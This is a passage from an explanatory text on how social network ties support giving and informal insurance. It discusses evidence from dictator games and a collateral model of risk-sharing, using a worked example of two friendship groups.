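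Long ties also reduced giving to direct contacts, which fell by about seven percentage points when a tenth of the local ties were moved to random places. There was no clear effect on giving to people three or four steps away. All of these results depend on people copying whoever earns the most, but the largest experiment on fixed networks found that players did not respond to one another's earnings.

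Some evidence on how real people give comes from dictator games, in which one person decides how much to give to another, who has no say. In *Trust and Social Collateral*, which presents an earlier version of the borrowing model, Mobius and Szeidl (2007) used these games and found that the amounts people gave fitted the model's predictions about who trusts whom in a network.

### Insurance against shared misfortune

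Friends who help each other after a bad harvest or an illness provide a kind of insurance. Karlan and colleagues describe later work on this by Ambrus, Mobius and Szeidl. It found that the collateral model implies mostly local insurance, because people closer together in the network can rely on larger promises. It also found that a community shares risk well only if larger groups within it have more ties to everyone else. Villages often meet this condition because people tend to have friends nearby in several directions.

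Ella's and Farid's groups do not meet it. If only Ben falls ill, he can rely on each of his four friends for up to £100. If a flood ruins all five friends at once, they can count on at most £10 in total from Farid's group, because the only tie between the groups is worth £10.

People who can best hold each other to a promise of help thus often need help at the same time, just as both partners in Zenou's pairs can be out of work together. Suppose each person's harvest fails one year in five. If Ana and Ben farm the same valley and their harvests always fail together, Ben's promise to help Ana is worthless. If Farid's harvest fails independently, he will have something to spare in four out of five of her bad years. But with only a weak tie between their groups, she has little hold over him if he refuses to share. A relative who has moved away, or a faraway friend who also knows her sister,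 would protect her better than either man.
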